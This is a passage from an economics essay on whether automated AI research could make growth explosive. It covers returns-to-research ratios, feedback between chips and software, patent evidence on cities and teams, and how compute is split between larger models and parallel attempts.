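The formula gives the earliest possible date, since it assumes that capital always keeps up with output. As growth speeds up, capital falls further behind what output could pay for, so research gets less capital than the formula assumes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the feedback from AI systems to the research that produces their successors, adds a limit specific to AI. Once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle determines how quickly improvements can compound. The acceleration can also end because research gets harder, which in the notation used here means that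 β rises above λ.

### Which kind of technology β describes

Trammell and Korinek also give a condition that looks easier to meet. It applies to an economy where capital does part of the work in production as well as all the work in research. With a constant population, output is

Y ∝ A · K^α

where α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes capital, and the extra capital raises output again. If the capital stock stays in proportion to output, K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). A 1% improvement in technology therefore brings 1/(1−α)% more capital into research, and growth is explosive if

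λ/(1−α) > β

If we set α to capital's share of income, about one third, research capital grows by 1.5% for each 1% growth in technology, so λ/β has to exceed 2/3 instead of 1. λ would have to more than double if λ/β starts at 1/3, but rise by just over a ninth if it starts at 3/5.

But A has changed its meaning. Earlier it stood for labour-augmenting technology, where a 1% rise eventually raises output per worker by 1%, with the growth of the capital stock already counted. In the new formula it stands for neutral technology, where a 1% rise raises output by 1% with the same capital and by 1.5% after capital has caught up. The same history looks faster in labour-augmenting units, so an economy with neutral growth of 1% a year has labour-augmenting growth of 1.5%. Because β is the slowdown in research per 1% of technology, it shrinks when each step of technology counts for more:

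β (labour-augmenting) = (1 − α) · β (neutral)

A neutral β of 3 is therefore a labour-augmenting β of 2. The original condition, λ > β, gives λ > 2 with the labour-augmenting β, and the new condition gives the same result with the neutral β, so they are the same condition in different units. Trammell and Korinek call the new condition weaker, and it is if β has the same value in both formulas. Anyone who applies the new condition to a β already in labour-augmenting units counts the growth of capital twice.

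The threshold therefore depends on whether the estimated β is for neutral or labour-augmenting productivity. Bloom and colleagues tracked total factor productivity, which is normally a neutral measure. If their β of about 3 is neutral, the American λ/β is 1/2 in labour-augmenting units, and λ would have to double rather than triple. Growth economists sometimes convert productivity into labour-augmenting units before estimating, and the original thresholds still apply to ratios obtained that way. Ekerdt and Wu's 3/5 needs the same check. The choice of units changes the threshold about as much as many of the disputed facts about research do.

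A higher α makes the threshold easier to reach even if λ doesn't change. If machines took over more of production and α rose above 2/3, a neutral ratio of 1/3 would be enough for explosive growth. With a ratio of 3/5, α would have to be above 0.4. If capital could replace people in production altogether, only natural resources would keep α below 1. Trammell and Korinek put the natural resource share of income at less than 5%, so α could reach 0.95, and a λ/β of just over 0.05 would then be enough. Larger research systems matter most for the outcome if people remain essential to production.

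### Chips and AI software

The ratio λ/β may already be above 1 in the two fields that supply automated researchers. Semiconductor efficiency doubled roughly every 18 months for decades, while the number of people working on it grew a fifth as fast. Trammell and Korinek infer a λ/β of about 5, assuming that chip research didn't benefit from advances in other industries. If it did, some of the gains came from other people's work and the true ratio is lower.

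Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, has the most detailed estimates for AI software. They consider what would happen if AI did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. A software improvement that halves the computing each AI researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so research input grows in proportion to software efficiency. Progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before. Eth and Davidson count how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which corresponds to λ/β with λ set to 1.

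Their best-documented case is image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers. The central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

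Eth and Davidson then adjust for improvements that these figures leave out, such as better use of a model after training and entirely new capabilities. They think each could raise the ratio by up to a factor of two, and their best guess is 1 to 4. But the historical improvements came while computing power was growing fast, which let researchers run more and larger experiments. For a fixed stock of chips, they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2. Both adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range extends both above and below the threshold.

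Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count computing power as part of research effort from the start. They measure the growth of effort by averaging the growth in researchers, in computing for experiments and in computing for automated researchers, weighting each by what laboratories spend on it. In steady growth, the ratio is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, as in the aggregate estimate. In the figures they collect, estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for everything that goes into a modern system. The staff of leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips 3.3-fold, but nobody has published data on the computing that automated researchers use. Pairing the slowest efficiency growth with the fastest growth in effort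 gives a ratio of about 0.3, and the opposite pairing gives more than 3.

In some of these fields, λ could fall without taking research below the threshold. If the ratio for chips is 5, automated chip research could have a λ four fifths lower than that of human researchers and still be at the threshold. For software, at 1.4, λ could fall only about 30%, and copies that all think alike might lower it that much. At 0.5, the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, λ would have to double, whereas the aggregate estimate of 1/3 requires it to triple.

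The value of λ also affects the timing, separately from the ratio. Suppose software first doubles in a month and the ratio is 3. In Eth and Davidson's calculation, each doubling takes 63% as long as the previous one, so infinitely many doublings would take 2.7 months in total. They leave out duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ at 1. With λ = 0.5 and the same ratio, each doubling takes 79% as long as the previous one and the total is 4.8 months. With λ = 0.25, it is about nine months. At a ratio of 0.7, which is below the threshold, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

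All of this treats better software as equivalent to more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this view, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It proposes modelling the share of research tasks that AI can do separately from how efficiently it does them. The estimates for software mostly describe what happens when the number of researchers grows, rather than when each system gets larger.

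### Several feedback loops at once

Software, chips and the wider economy speed each other up, so none of them has to pass the threshold alone. Better software makes chip designers more productive, better chips can run more AI software researchers, and a richer economy can pay for more research on both. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research as a network of sectors that use each other's results, with higher output paying for further research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns in every sector.

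One can test whether growth would be explosive by listing every stock that accumulates, such as software efficiency or computing power, and estimating the percentage by which a 1% rise in each stock speeds up additions to itself and to each of the others. These percentages form a table, or matrix. Growth is explosive if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself, is above 1.

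A case with two sectors can be worked out by hand. Let automated researchers in software and in chip design both run on effective compute, which is chip efficiency times software efficiency, and leave out the economic loop. In software, steady growth requires β times the growth of software to equal λ times the growth of effective compute. Software therefore grows at its own λ/β times the growth rate of effective compute, and the same goes for chips. Adding the two growth rates has to give back the growth rate of effective compute, which is possible only if the ratios sum to exactly 1. If they sum to more, growth is explosive:

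(λ/β for software) + (λ/β for chips) > 1

Two sectors with ratios of 0.6 would produce explosive growth together, though neither would alone, because their ratios add up to more than 1. If AI can do only part of the work in chip design, that sector's ratio gets only part of its weight. Suppose that automating 5% of the tasks gives the ratio 5% of its full weight. A chip design ratio of 5 then contributes 0.25, so software needs a ratio above 0.75. At 10% automation, chip design contributes 0.5, and software needs a ratio above 0.5.

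Davidson and colleagues find something similar in a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% of the work automated in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. This result holds even if larger systems have no advantage over copies, but it assumes that the recent rates of improvement in chips and software reflect high returns to research, which is less certain for software. According to the paper, the result also holds when there are tasks AI can't yet do, as long as automation spreads to them fast enough.

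Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also gives rough odds for each loop. It presents its reasoning in words and leaves the mathematics to later work. It puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%. The figure is about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips.

Nobody has fully automated AI research yet, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback loop is while people are still part of it. They multiply three quantities: the return to research (λ/β), the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and the percentage by which capability rises when software becomes 1% more efficient. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from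 many tests of AI models. They calculate that to reach the threshold, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents came into use.

This puts the loop at roughly 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. If nothing else changed, λ would have to rise by two thirds. Ekerdt and Wu's ratio implies the same increase for the whole economy, but the match is a coincidence. Cunningham and colleagues call their figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation and point to ample evidence that the 9% has been rising. If it reached 15% because AI had taken over more of the research, the loop would sustain itself at the current λ.

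## What human research gains from laboratories, teams and cities

Researchers gather in laboratories, and laboratories gather in cities. Trammell and Korinek argue for larger AI systems by analogy with this clustering, which economists have studied as agglomeration, the productivity that people or firms gain by working close together. If agglomeration has greatly raised the returns to human research, much closer integration might raise them again. Most of the evidence comes from patents, and the estimates range from no detectable gain to about 20% more patents per head each time a city doubles in size or density.

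### How invention grows with the size of a city

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes and summarised each quantity they looked at with a power law:

Y ∝ N^b

N is the city's population, Y is a quantity such as the number of new patents, and b is the percentage by which Y rises when the population is 1% larger. If b is 1, patents per head are the same in small cities and large ones. If b is 1.2, a city twice as large produces 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as many patents, which is 15% more per head. If b is below 1, larger cities have less of Y per head. For road surface, b is 0.83, so a city twice as large has about 1.8 times as much road.

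The number of new patents was proportional to a city's population raised to the power 1.27. A city twice as large therefore has about 2.4 times as many new patents, or 21% more per resident. *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (2008) suggests that the network of contacts among residents produces this pattern.

But most of the apparent gain from city size seems to come from larger cities having more researchers per head, which means more research input rather than a higher λ. In Bettencourt and colleagues' figures, the exponent is 1.25 for the number of inventors and 1.34 for private research employment. The exponent for patents per inventor is only 0.02, so in a city twice as large, each inventor has about 1.4% more patents. Patents per private research worker are about 5% lower. The per-inventor figure may be too low, because people only count as inventors if they patent something,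 whereas research workers count either way.

The exponents may also be too high. According to the review *Urban Scaling* (2026), most analyses find weaker scaling than Bettencourt's 2013 theoretical model predicts, and some researchers dispute the methods.

Carlino, Chatterjee and Hunt (2006), in *Urban Density and the Rate of Invention*, studied the density of jobs in cities as well as city size. They compared patents per head in 280 American metropolitan areas during the 1990s, allowing for differences in industry, education and spending on university research. A city with twice as many jobs per square mile, meaning the same number of jobs on half the land, had about 20% more patents per head. Bettencourt and colleagues' figure of 21% is almost the same, but it is for a city with twice as many people.

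Carlino and colleagues also found that patents per head were highest at about 2,200 jobs per square mile, roughly the density of Baltimore or Philadelphia, and in cities of fewer than a million people. Above that density, denser cities had fewer patents per head.

None of these studies measures technological progress directly. Carlino and colleagues point out that firms in crowded places may find it harder to keep secrets, so they may patent things that a firm in a small town would hide. Patents also differ enormously in value, which can be allowed for by weighting each patent by how often later patents cite it. *What Explains the Quantity and Quality of Local Inventive Activity* reports that this weighting barely changes the result for density but greatly changes the result for city size. Education was the most important influence on local patenting. Places with 1% more college-educated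 adults had about 1% more patents per head.

### Better places or better inventors

Comparing cities can't show whether a place makes people more inventive or whether inventive people move there. Moretti (2019), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, tried to separate the two using US patents filed between 1971 and 2007. He defined a cluster as the inventors working in one broad field in one city, and tested whether the most prolific tenth of inventors patented more when their cluster was larger. He compared each inventor with the same person in other years, so inventors who are always exceptionally productive don't distort the result. He also allowed for differences between firms and for anything that affected a whole city in a particular year.

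The elasticity was 0.066, so an inventor in a cluster twice as large produced about 4.7% more patents a year. A computer scientist who moved from the median cluster (Gainesville, Florida) to one larger than three quarters of the others (Richmond, Virginia) would produce 12% more. Moretti also calculated that spreading the inventors in each field evenly across the country's cities would reduce the total number of patents by 11%.

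When he also compared each inventor with themselves, the elasticity roughly doubled to 0.091. That would mean inventors in large clusters were slightly less able than others, all else equal, although he had expected large clusters to attract better inventors. The elasticity fell again once he allowed for changes affecting whole cities.

The effect was larger in the two fields that matter most for AI. Using fewer controls, Moretti found elasticities of 0.19 for computer science and 0.26 for semiconductors, compared with 0.11 for all fields.

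Moretti's other evidence comes from Rochester, New York. In 1996 the photography company Kodak employed more than half of the city's inventors. As digital cameras replaced film, Kodak lost 84% of them, and the city's cluster shrank by about half compared with clusters elsewhere. By 2007, inventors who had worked in Rochester in 1996, but not for Kodak or in photography, had become about a fifth less productive compared with similar inventors in other cities. That corresponds to an elasticity of roughly 0.3, more than four times his national estimate. But losing its main employer hurts a city in many ways, and Moretti's attempts to exclude one of them, the loss of business among Kodak's suppliers, don't rule out the others.

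These results were influential before anyone checked the calculations closely. In a comment with the same title, Wiebe (2026) reports two major errors. Moretti had tested whether inventors' productivity was already rising before they moved to larger clusters, but the test didn't use the change in cluster size that came from moving. A corrected test shows no effect of moving. To exclude purely local causes such as subsidies, Moretti had also used the growth of firms in other cities to predict changes in local clusters. The data weren't sorted by city, so the code subtracted one city's figures from another's. With the error fixed, the effect is no longer statistically significant.

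Clusters may still have an effect despite the null result. Wiebe notes that the data may record some moves that never happened, which would hide a real effect. But without these two tests, the national estimate is only a correlation. The *American Economic Review*, which had published Moretti's paper, accepted the comment. In a summary for general readers, *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe advises them not to change their minds much because of the original paper.

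Some of Wiebe's other corrections would strengthen the case for larger systems if the correlation is causal. Moretti had found about the same elasticity in clusters of every size. After fixing another coding error, Wiebe found 0.02 in the smallest quarter of clusters and 0.14 in the largest, so the gain from further growth increases with size. On these estimates, spreading top inventors evenly across cities would cut their patents by 24%. However, patents from larger clusters receive fewer citations each, and the less prolific 90% of inventors patent slightly less when their cluster is larger. Weighting patents by citations and including all inventors reduces the national loss to 12%, close to Moretti's original figure.

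Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, estimate causal effects differently, relying on the fact that top inventors sometimes move because of state income taxes. A tax rise in New Jersey can send some of them to California, and it has no obvious reason to affect Californian inventors in any other way. Using tax differences to predict moves between 1977 and 2009, Murata and Nakajima estimate that one more top inventor raises the number of patents by local inventors by 6%. The increase was 4% among local inventors who had never worked with the newcomer and belonged to different organisations.

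This is probably the best recent evidence that ideas spread through a place without formal collaboration. But it is hard to convert into a value of λ, because it shows what happens when unusually productive people arrive, not when ordinary researchers are added. The 6% increase also can't apply everywhere. One area received 81 top inventors in a single year, and 81 successive 6% increases would have multiplied its patents more than a hundredfold.

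Moretti himself lists several studies that found no positive spillovers. In one, the economist Fabian Waldinger studied German science departments after the Nazi government dismissed many of their professors, and found that the colleagues who stayed didn't become less productive.

### Larger teams and more distant ones

Members of a team share far more than neighbours in a city do, so teams should show more clearly what integration can do. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi published *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, a study of about 20 million papers and 2 million patents. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Team papers also received more citations than single-author papers, about twice as many by 2000.

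A team with three or four times as many authors but only twice as many citations has fewer citations per author. Citations per author are only a rough guide to productivity, because authors divide their time between papers and some contribute very little, but the lower figure doesn't suggest increasing returns. Teams may have grown because modern problems need more kinds of expertise, rather than because larger teams make each member more productive. Freund (2026) discusses the rise of team patenting alongside the fall in research productivity, and harder problems could explain both.

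Larger teams also seem to do a different kind of work. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). A paper has probably opened a new direction if later papers cite it but not the earlier work it drew on, and has probably extended an existing direction if they cite both. Small teams were more likely to open new directions and large teams to extend existing ones. People choose teams to suit their problems, so adding members to a small team wouldn't necessarily make it less original. Still, if large groups of people are better at developing ideas than at finding new ones, their output could rise quickly for a while, until they ran short of ideas to develop.

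Distance matters in a similar way. In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023), Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu compared teams in one place with teams spread across several, using about 20 million papers and 4 million patents. Remote teams were less likely to produce disruptive work. Their members shared technical tasks more often but were less likely to work out the basic idea of a project together. This fits the claim that slow communication hinders research, and it suggests that the effect is strongest when people are deciding what to do. Phone calls also seem to accompany meetings rather than replace them, since *Urban Scaling* finds that people in denser cities make more mobile phone calls.

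Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, gives a simple reason why a laboratory might have diminishing returns even if its members communicate perfectly. Its leader has only so much attention. Call the leader's judgement J and the work of carrying out projects X. The laboratory's output is then

J^(1−e) · X^e

where e is below 1. Fourie assumes values of e between 0.4 and 0.8. At 0.6, doubling the work that a laboratory carries out raises output by about 52%, because each project gets less of the leader's attention. Doubling judgement as well would double output.

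Applied to AI, the model gives integrated systems a clear advantage if a larger system has proportionally more judgement while a group of copies must take direction from one coordinator. But this would raise the exponent only to 1, and the copies would have the same advantage if each could direct its own projects.

It is too early to see any of this in real laboratories. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers and more than 36,000 of their preprints, and detected no effect of AI on the number of authors per paper up to the end of 2025. Social scientists only began to use coding agents in large numbers around that time, so the data mostly predate that change.

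### Population and ideas over the very long run

The farmstead analogy is about population. The classic study of population and technology, the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), covers a much longer period than patent records do. It combines two old ideas. The first is that for most of history, better technology let the land feed more people instead of making each person richer. The second is that more people have more ideas.

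The notation of the growth model shows how this loop works. Let output be A · L^(1−s), where s is land's share of income and the amount of land is fixed. If income per person stays at the level needed for survival, A · L^(−s) must be constant, so the level of technology is proportional to L^s. Substituting this into the idea production function gives the growth rate of population:

g_L ∝ L^(λ−sβ)

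Population growth therefore accelerates if λ/β is greater than s. This is the same kind of feedback as in automated research, with people in place of computing capital. In Kremer's simplest version, λ is 1 and β is 0, so the growth rate is proportional to the population. World population figures fit this surprisingly well from prehistory until the 1960s, when growth began to slow because richer families were having fewer children. However, the figures for most of that period are little more than informed guesses.

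If land's share was one third, a λ/β of 1/3, the estimate from modern America, is exactly on the threshold, and population growth would have stayed constant instead of accelerating. So if Kremer's account is right, the ratio must once have been higher. The difficulty of finding new ideas may have risen more slowly when technology was simple. Or λ may have been higher because larger populations were better connected, with more towns, more trade and eventually writing. The second explanation applies the farmstead analogy to all of history, but Kremer's data can't distinguish it from the first.

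He also used something close to a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the rest of the world. If ideas depend on the number of people who can share them, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them. Population densities around 1500 fit this prediction: Europe, Asia and Africa together had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas less than 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Geography and domesticable animals differed too, so population isn't the only possible explanation.

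The isolated regions lacked access to other people's discoveries. Copies of an AI system don't have this problem, since they can exchange files. Kremer's comparison is good evidence that cutting a population into isolated parts slows progress, but it is little help in judging whether parts that already share their results would gain from merging.

### What is left for integration to add

Bloom and colleagues' data begin in the 1930s, when many American researchers already worked in company laboratories, universities and large cities. Research has become more concentrated since then. By 2007, ten cities had 70% of the country's computer science inventors and 79% of its semiconductor inventors, and Moretti reports that such shares had grown since 1971. The ratio of 1/3 therefore already includes whatever researchers gain from working near each other.

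To see how serious that mistake would have been, suppose the number of clusters stays the same while the research workforce grows, so each cluster grows in proportion. If each researcher's output rises with cluster size with elasticity θ, agglomeration adds θ to λ. Subtracting θ from λ and dividing by β gives the λ/β that isolated researchers would have had. The table uses two pairs of values that fit the American record equally well.

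| Estimate of θ | λ/β without agglomeration if λ = 1/3, β = 1 | λ/β without agglomeration if λ = 1, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (Moretti, all clusters) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 0.14 (Wiebe, largest clusters) | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 0.26 (Carlino and colleagues, density) | 0.07 | 0.25 |

In the case most favourable to agglomeration, ignoring it would have made the ratio almost five times too low. In the least favourable case, the error is about 7%, and if the corrected tests of Moretti's data, which show no effect, are correct, there is no error. The table also favours agglomeration because it treats every additional patent as an equal step forward, and the last row uses patents per resident rather than per researcher.

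Organisation can therefore change the measured returns to research, but the analogy doesn't show that another change as large as the one needed is available. With β = 1, λ has to rise by about 0.67 to reach the explosive threshold, which is ten times Moretti's elasticity and two and a half times the one from Carlino and colleagues' estimate for density. If the starting ratio is 3/5, the required rise is 0.4, about six times Moretti's elasticity and one and a half times the one from Carlino and colleagues. These gains would have to come on top of what laboratories and cities already provide.

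Since the 1930s, researchers have gained cheap telephone calls, air travel, email and video meetings, yet research productivity has kept falling. Better communication must have helped, but not enough to reverse the decline. The figure of 1/3 may even be too high, since some of the progress came from better communication rather than from adding researchers.

Trammell and Korinek could reply that none of these inventions changed the limit they have in mind. A scientist with a video link still speaks and reads at the same speed as a scientist in 1930, and cities bring people together without connecting their brains. If the slow link between brain and world is the main reason research has diminishing returns, even the best laboratory is still a group of separate minds that communicate well, and we can learn little from cities about what would happen if that link were no longer a limit. This reply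 is reasonable, but it removes most of the analogy's value as evidence. The less an integrated system resembles anything people have tried, the less we can learn about it from the gains from laboratories and cities.

Whether agglomeration raises λ also depends on whether a country's additional researchers join existing clusters or form new ones. If they make existing clusters larger, each researcher becomes more productive. If clusters stop growing at some best size and newcomers form new ones, the new researchers are only as productive as the old ones, so agglomeration provides a one-time gain from having cities but adds nothing to λ. Carlino and colleagues' estimate that the best city size is under a million people supports this second case, while Wiebe's corrected elasticities, which are highest in the largest clusters, support the first.

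AI systems could also reach a best size, though for partly different reasons. Computers don't need housing or commutes, and a company doesn't need to keep secrets from its own machines, but the parts of a system do have to share limited power, cooling and fast connections. The closest equivalent to a crowded city may be a crowded shared memory. The more parts write to it, the more each part has to search through to find what it needs. Once the extra searching outweighed the benefit of adding another part, it would make sense to start a second system, for the same reason that it makes sense to build a second city.

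A laboratory that owns the whole system would at least choose its size better than people choose the size of a city through their separate decisions to move. Someone who moves to a city ignores the traffic they add and the ideas they bring to strangers. Murata and Nakajima estimate that inventors with no connection to a newcomer still gained 4%, a benefit that neither the newcomer nor the newcomer's employer has much reason to consider. A single owner would count all the costs and benefits, which should let AI systems gain more from integration than people gain from cities. This should hold even if the best size is modest, though the gain might only happen once.

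## Trading a larger model against more parallel runs

AI developers choose between size and number whenever they allocate computing power, and this choice is much easier to test than the growth of a city. Their three main options are to train a model with more parameters (or weights) on more text, to let a trained model reason for longer before it answers, and to run a trained model many times on the same problem and select one of the answers.

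*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls longer reasoning sequential, because later steps depend on earlier ones, and calls separate runs parallel. In one long run, the model can use its own intermediate results, as the parts of an integrated system would, but separate runs share no information.

### What a lower loss is worth

The best-known results about model size concern the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token (a word or part of a word), it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published a formula for it, known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

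Loss = E + c/M^x + d/D^y

M is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and c, d, x and y are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Training takes about 6 · M · D arithmetic operations. As the budget for these operations increases, the loss is lowest if M and D grow at about the same rate, so each grows roughly with the square root of the budget. With ten times the budget, the best model is about 3.2 times as large and is trained on about 3.2 times as much text. If x and y were both 0.3, this would reduce the part of the loss above E by 29%.

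To estimate research output from loss, we also need to know how loss affects success on tasks and how completed tasks affect technological progress. The link between loss and task success is often S-shaped, so the same fall in loss can change the success rate a lot or hardly at all. For example, a fall that triples the odds of success could raise the success rate from 1% to 3%, from 50% to 75%, or from 97% to 99%. Even the last increase could be important for long projects. If a hundred steps all have to succeed, the chance of finishing is 5% with a 97% success rate per step and 37% with a 99% rate. The effect of completed tasks on technological progress depends on which tasks were holding research back. We therefore can't infer γ, the returns to size in research, from a smooth loss curve alone.

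### Streams that share one model

In *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025) measured how many parameters would have to be added to a model to match the gain from extra parallel computation. They ran the same model on the same text in P parallel streams. Each stream put a different prefix before the text, so their predictions differed slightly. A small additional network then weighted these predictions and combined them into one prediction for the next token. The model learned the prefixes and the weighting in training, and each stream added only about 0.2% to the number of parameters.

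In their theory, using P equally weighted streams multiplies the part of the loss above E by ρ + (1 − ρ)/P, where ρ is the correlation between any two streams' errors. Extra streams therefore help less when their errors are more correlated, as with copies that think alike.

Chen and colleagues couldn't predict the correlation, so they trained models with up to 4.4 billion parameters and eight streams and fitted a curve to the results. Going from one stream to two helped about as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. They therefore used a logarithm:

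equivalent parameters = M · (1 + h · ln P)

The constant h was 0.39 for computer code and 0.33 for general text, so eight streams were equivalent to about 1.8 times as many parameters for code and 1.7 times as many for text. But eight streams need about eight times as many operations, enough to run a model eight times as large. The streams helped more on coding tests, where a model with 1.6 billion parameters and eight streams matched one with 4.4 billion parameters, but that is still only 2.75 times as many.

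Parallel streams have an advantage over a larger model when memory is scarce, because they all use the same parameters. With one request at a time, running eight streams on the 1.6-billion-parameter model added 1/22 as much memory use and one-sixth as much delay as enlarging the model to reach the same loss. The speed advantage shrinks when a computer serves many requests at once.

If the logarithmic relationship held far beyond eight streams, a thousand streams would be equivalent to only 3.7 times as many parameters. Chen and colleagues leave open whether it does. The comparison also understates the value of copies, because every stream predicts the same next token instead of working on different problems.

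### Many attempts and a reliable checker

Separate runs can achieve much more if each makes a complete attempt at a problem and something can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. When the overall chance is small, doubling the number of attempts nearly doubles it.

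Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Monkeys*. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it produced at least one working fix for 56%, and the software's own tests could show which fixes worked.

Mathematics problems were different because answers could not be checked automatically. When a small Llama model made 10,000 attempts at each problem instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the attempts rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when the final answer was selected by one of the usual methods, such as a majority vote or a model trained to score answers, the share of problems solved rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

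These results imply very different values of a, the returns to number. If the share of problems solved grows as n^a, a averages about 0.23 for the software faults. It is 0.64 for a small Gemma model that went from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming contests with 10,000 attempts, and about 0.005 for selecting mathematics answers. On any fixed list of problems, a must eventually fall to zero, because the share solved cannot exceed 100%.

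Recent models still have trouble choosing a correct answer from several candidates. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), five inexpensive models each wrote three candidate programs for each of 100 programming problems. Of the 500 sets of candidates, 457 included a correct program. When the model that wrote a set also chose from it, it submitted a correct program in 376 cases. Choosing by running the candidates on the examples published with each problem raised this to 453. Much of the difference arose because the models often failed to return a usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have raised the 376 to 437.

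The checker also affects how a laboratory should divide its budget between training and running. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds the compute used by repeated attempts to the Chinchilla calculation. It finds that a laboratory planning to make many attempts should build a much smaller model and train it on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so the same budget allows more attempts. But the models tested had fewer than a billion parameters, the tasks were simple, and the calculation assumes a perfect checker.

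Two theoretical models suggest limits to this result. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), putting more compute into attempts is better than putting more into training only if answers are scored well and the task is easy enough. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), training can make later attempts more productive. As long as it does, a laboratory should train more than it would if it assumed fixed returns to attempts.

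Brown and colleagues found that, even with perfect checking, the better choice between more runs and a larger model depended on the task. For the same number of operations, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters found correct answers to more of the mathematics problems than one with 70 billion, but the larger model usually did better on programming contests. Computers can easily check some research work, such as formal proofs or attempts to make a program faster, but there is no such test for deciding which question deserves a year of work.

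### One long run or several shorter ones

Experiments disagree on whether longer reasoning beats separate runs. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) compared the two methods on difficult science questions, giving both the same number of tokens. Repeatedly refining one answer beat voting among separate answers by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points at budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for tasks that require many steps in a row. Voting among separate outputs helped only slightly. A larger model was more reliable, and letting the original model reason step by step helped even more. One would expect this if early mistakes spoil later steps.

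*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found the opposite on mathematics. It tested small models trained to imitate a larger one. With 16,000 tokens, several separate lines of reasoning were about 22% more accurate than one line repeatedly extended with an instruction to wait and think more. Extending the line sometimes lowered accuracy. *ParaThinker* (2025) also found that a single line of reasoning stops improving after a while. A vote among 64 lines of up to 32,000 tokens each was much more accurate than one line could be.

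The disagreement may come mostly from differences in how long the runs were and how the models used the extra tokens. Longer reasoning helps if later steps build well on earlier ones, but a model that has settled on a wrong approach may gain more from a fresh start. If so, a laboratory should lengthen each run up to some best length and then add more runs. That would bring λ back towards a, unless better models could also make use of longer runs.

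*There Is No Free Loop* (2026) tested another way to get more from one run, by having a trained model repeat part of its internal computation in a loop. With the same computing power, a model with 0.8 billion parameters reached 57.3% accuracy with the loop and 54.8% without it. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters did not improve significantly. When the loop was added without further training, a larger model was a better use of computing power. A 14-billion-parameter model took about 1.3 times as long as a looped 8-billion-parameter model and scored significantly higher.

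The paper also shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. The smallest model often ran out of tokens before finishing its answer. Making it finish raised accuracy from 44% to 54%, more than the loop achieved without this fix. Fixing the problem for only one of the two methods would have made the worse method look better.

### What ten cents buys

Yang and colleagues give enough detail to compare the options at nearly equal budgets. They tested a cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a more expensive one, Claude Opus 5.5, on the same 60 competition mathematics problems. For about ten cents per problem, the results were:

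| How to spend the money | Cost per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, one answer | $0.103 | 57 of 60 |
| Flash, two answers and a vote | $0.098 | 47 of 60 |
| Flash, one answer that it then criticises and may revise | $0.096 | 48 of 60 |

One answer from Flash cost about five cents and solved 46 problems. Doubling the spending on Flash solved one or two more, while paying for Opus instead solved eleven more. Taking three answers from Flash and having Flash choose between them cost 17.6 cents and solved only 52.

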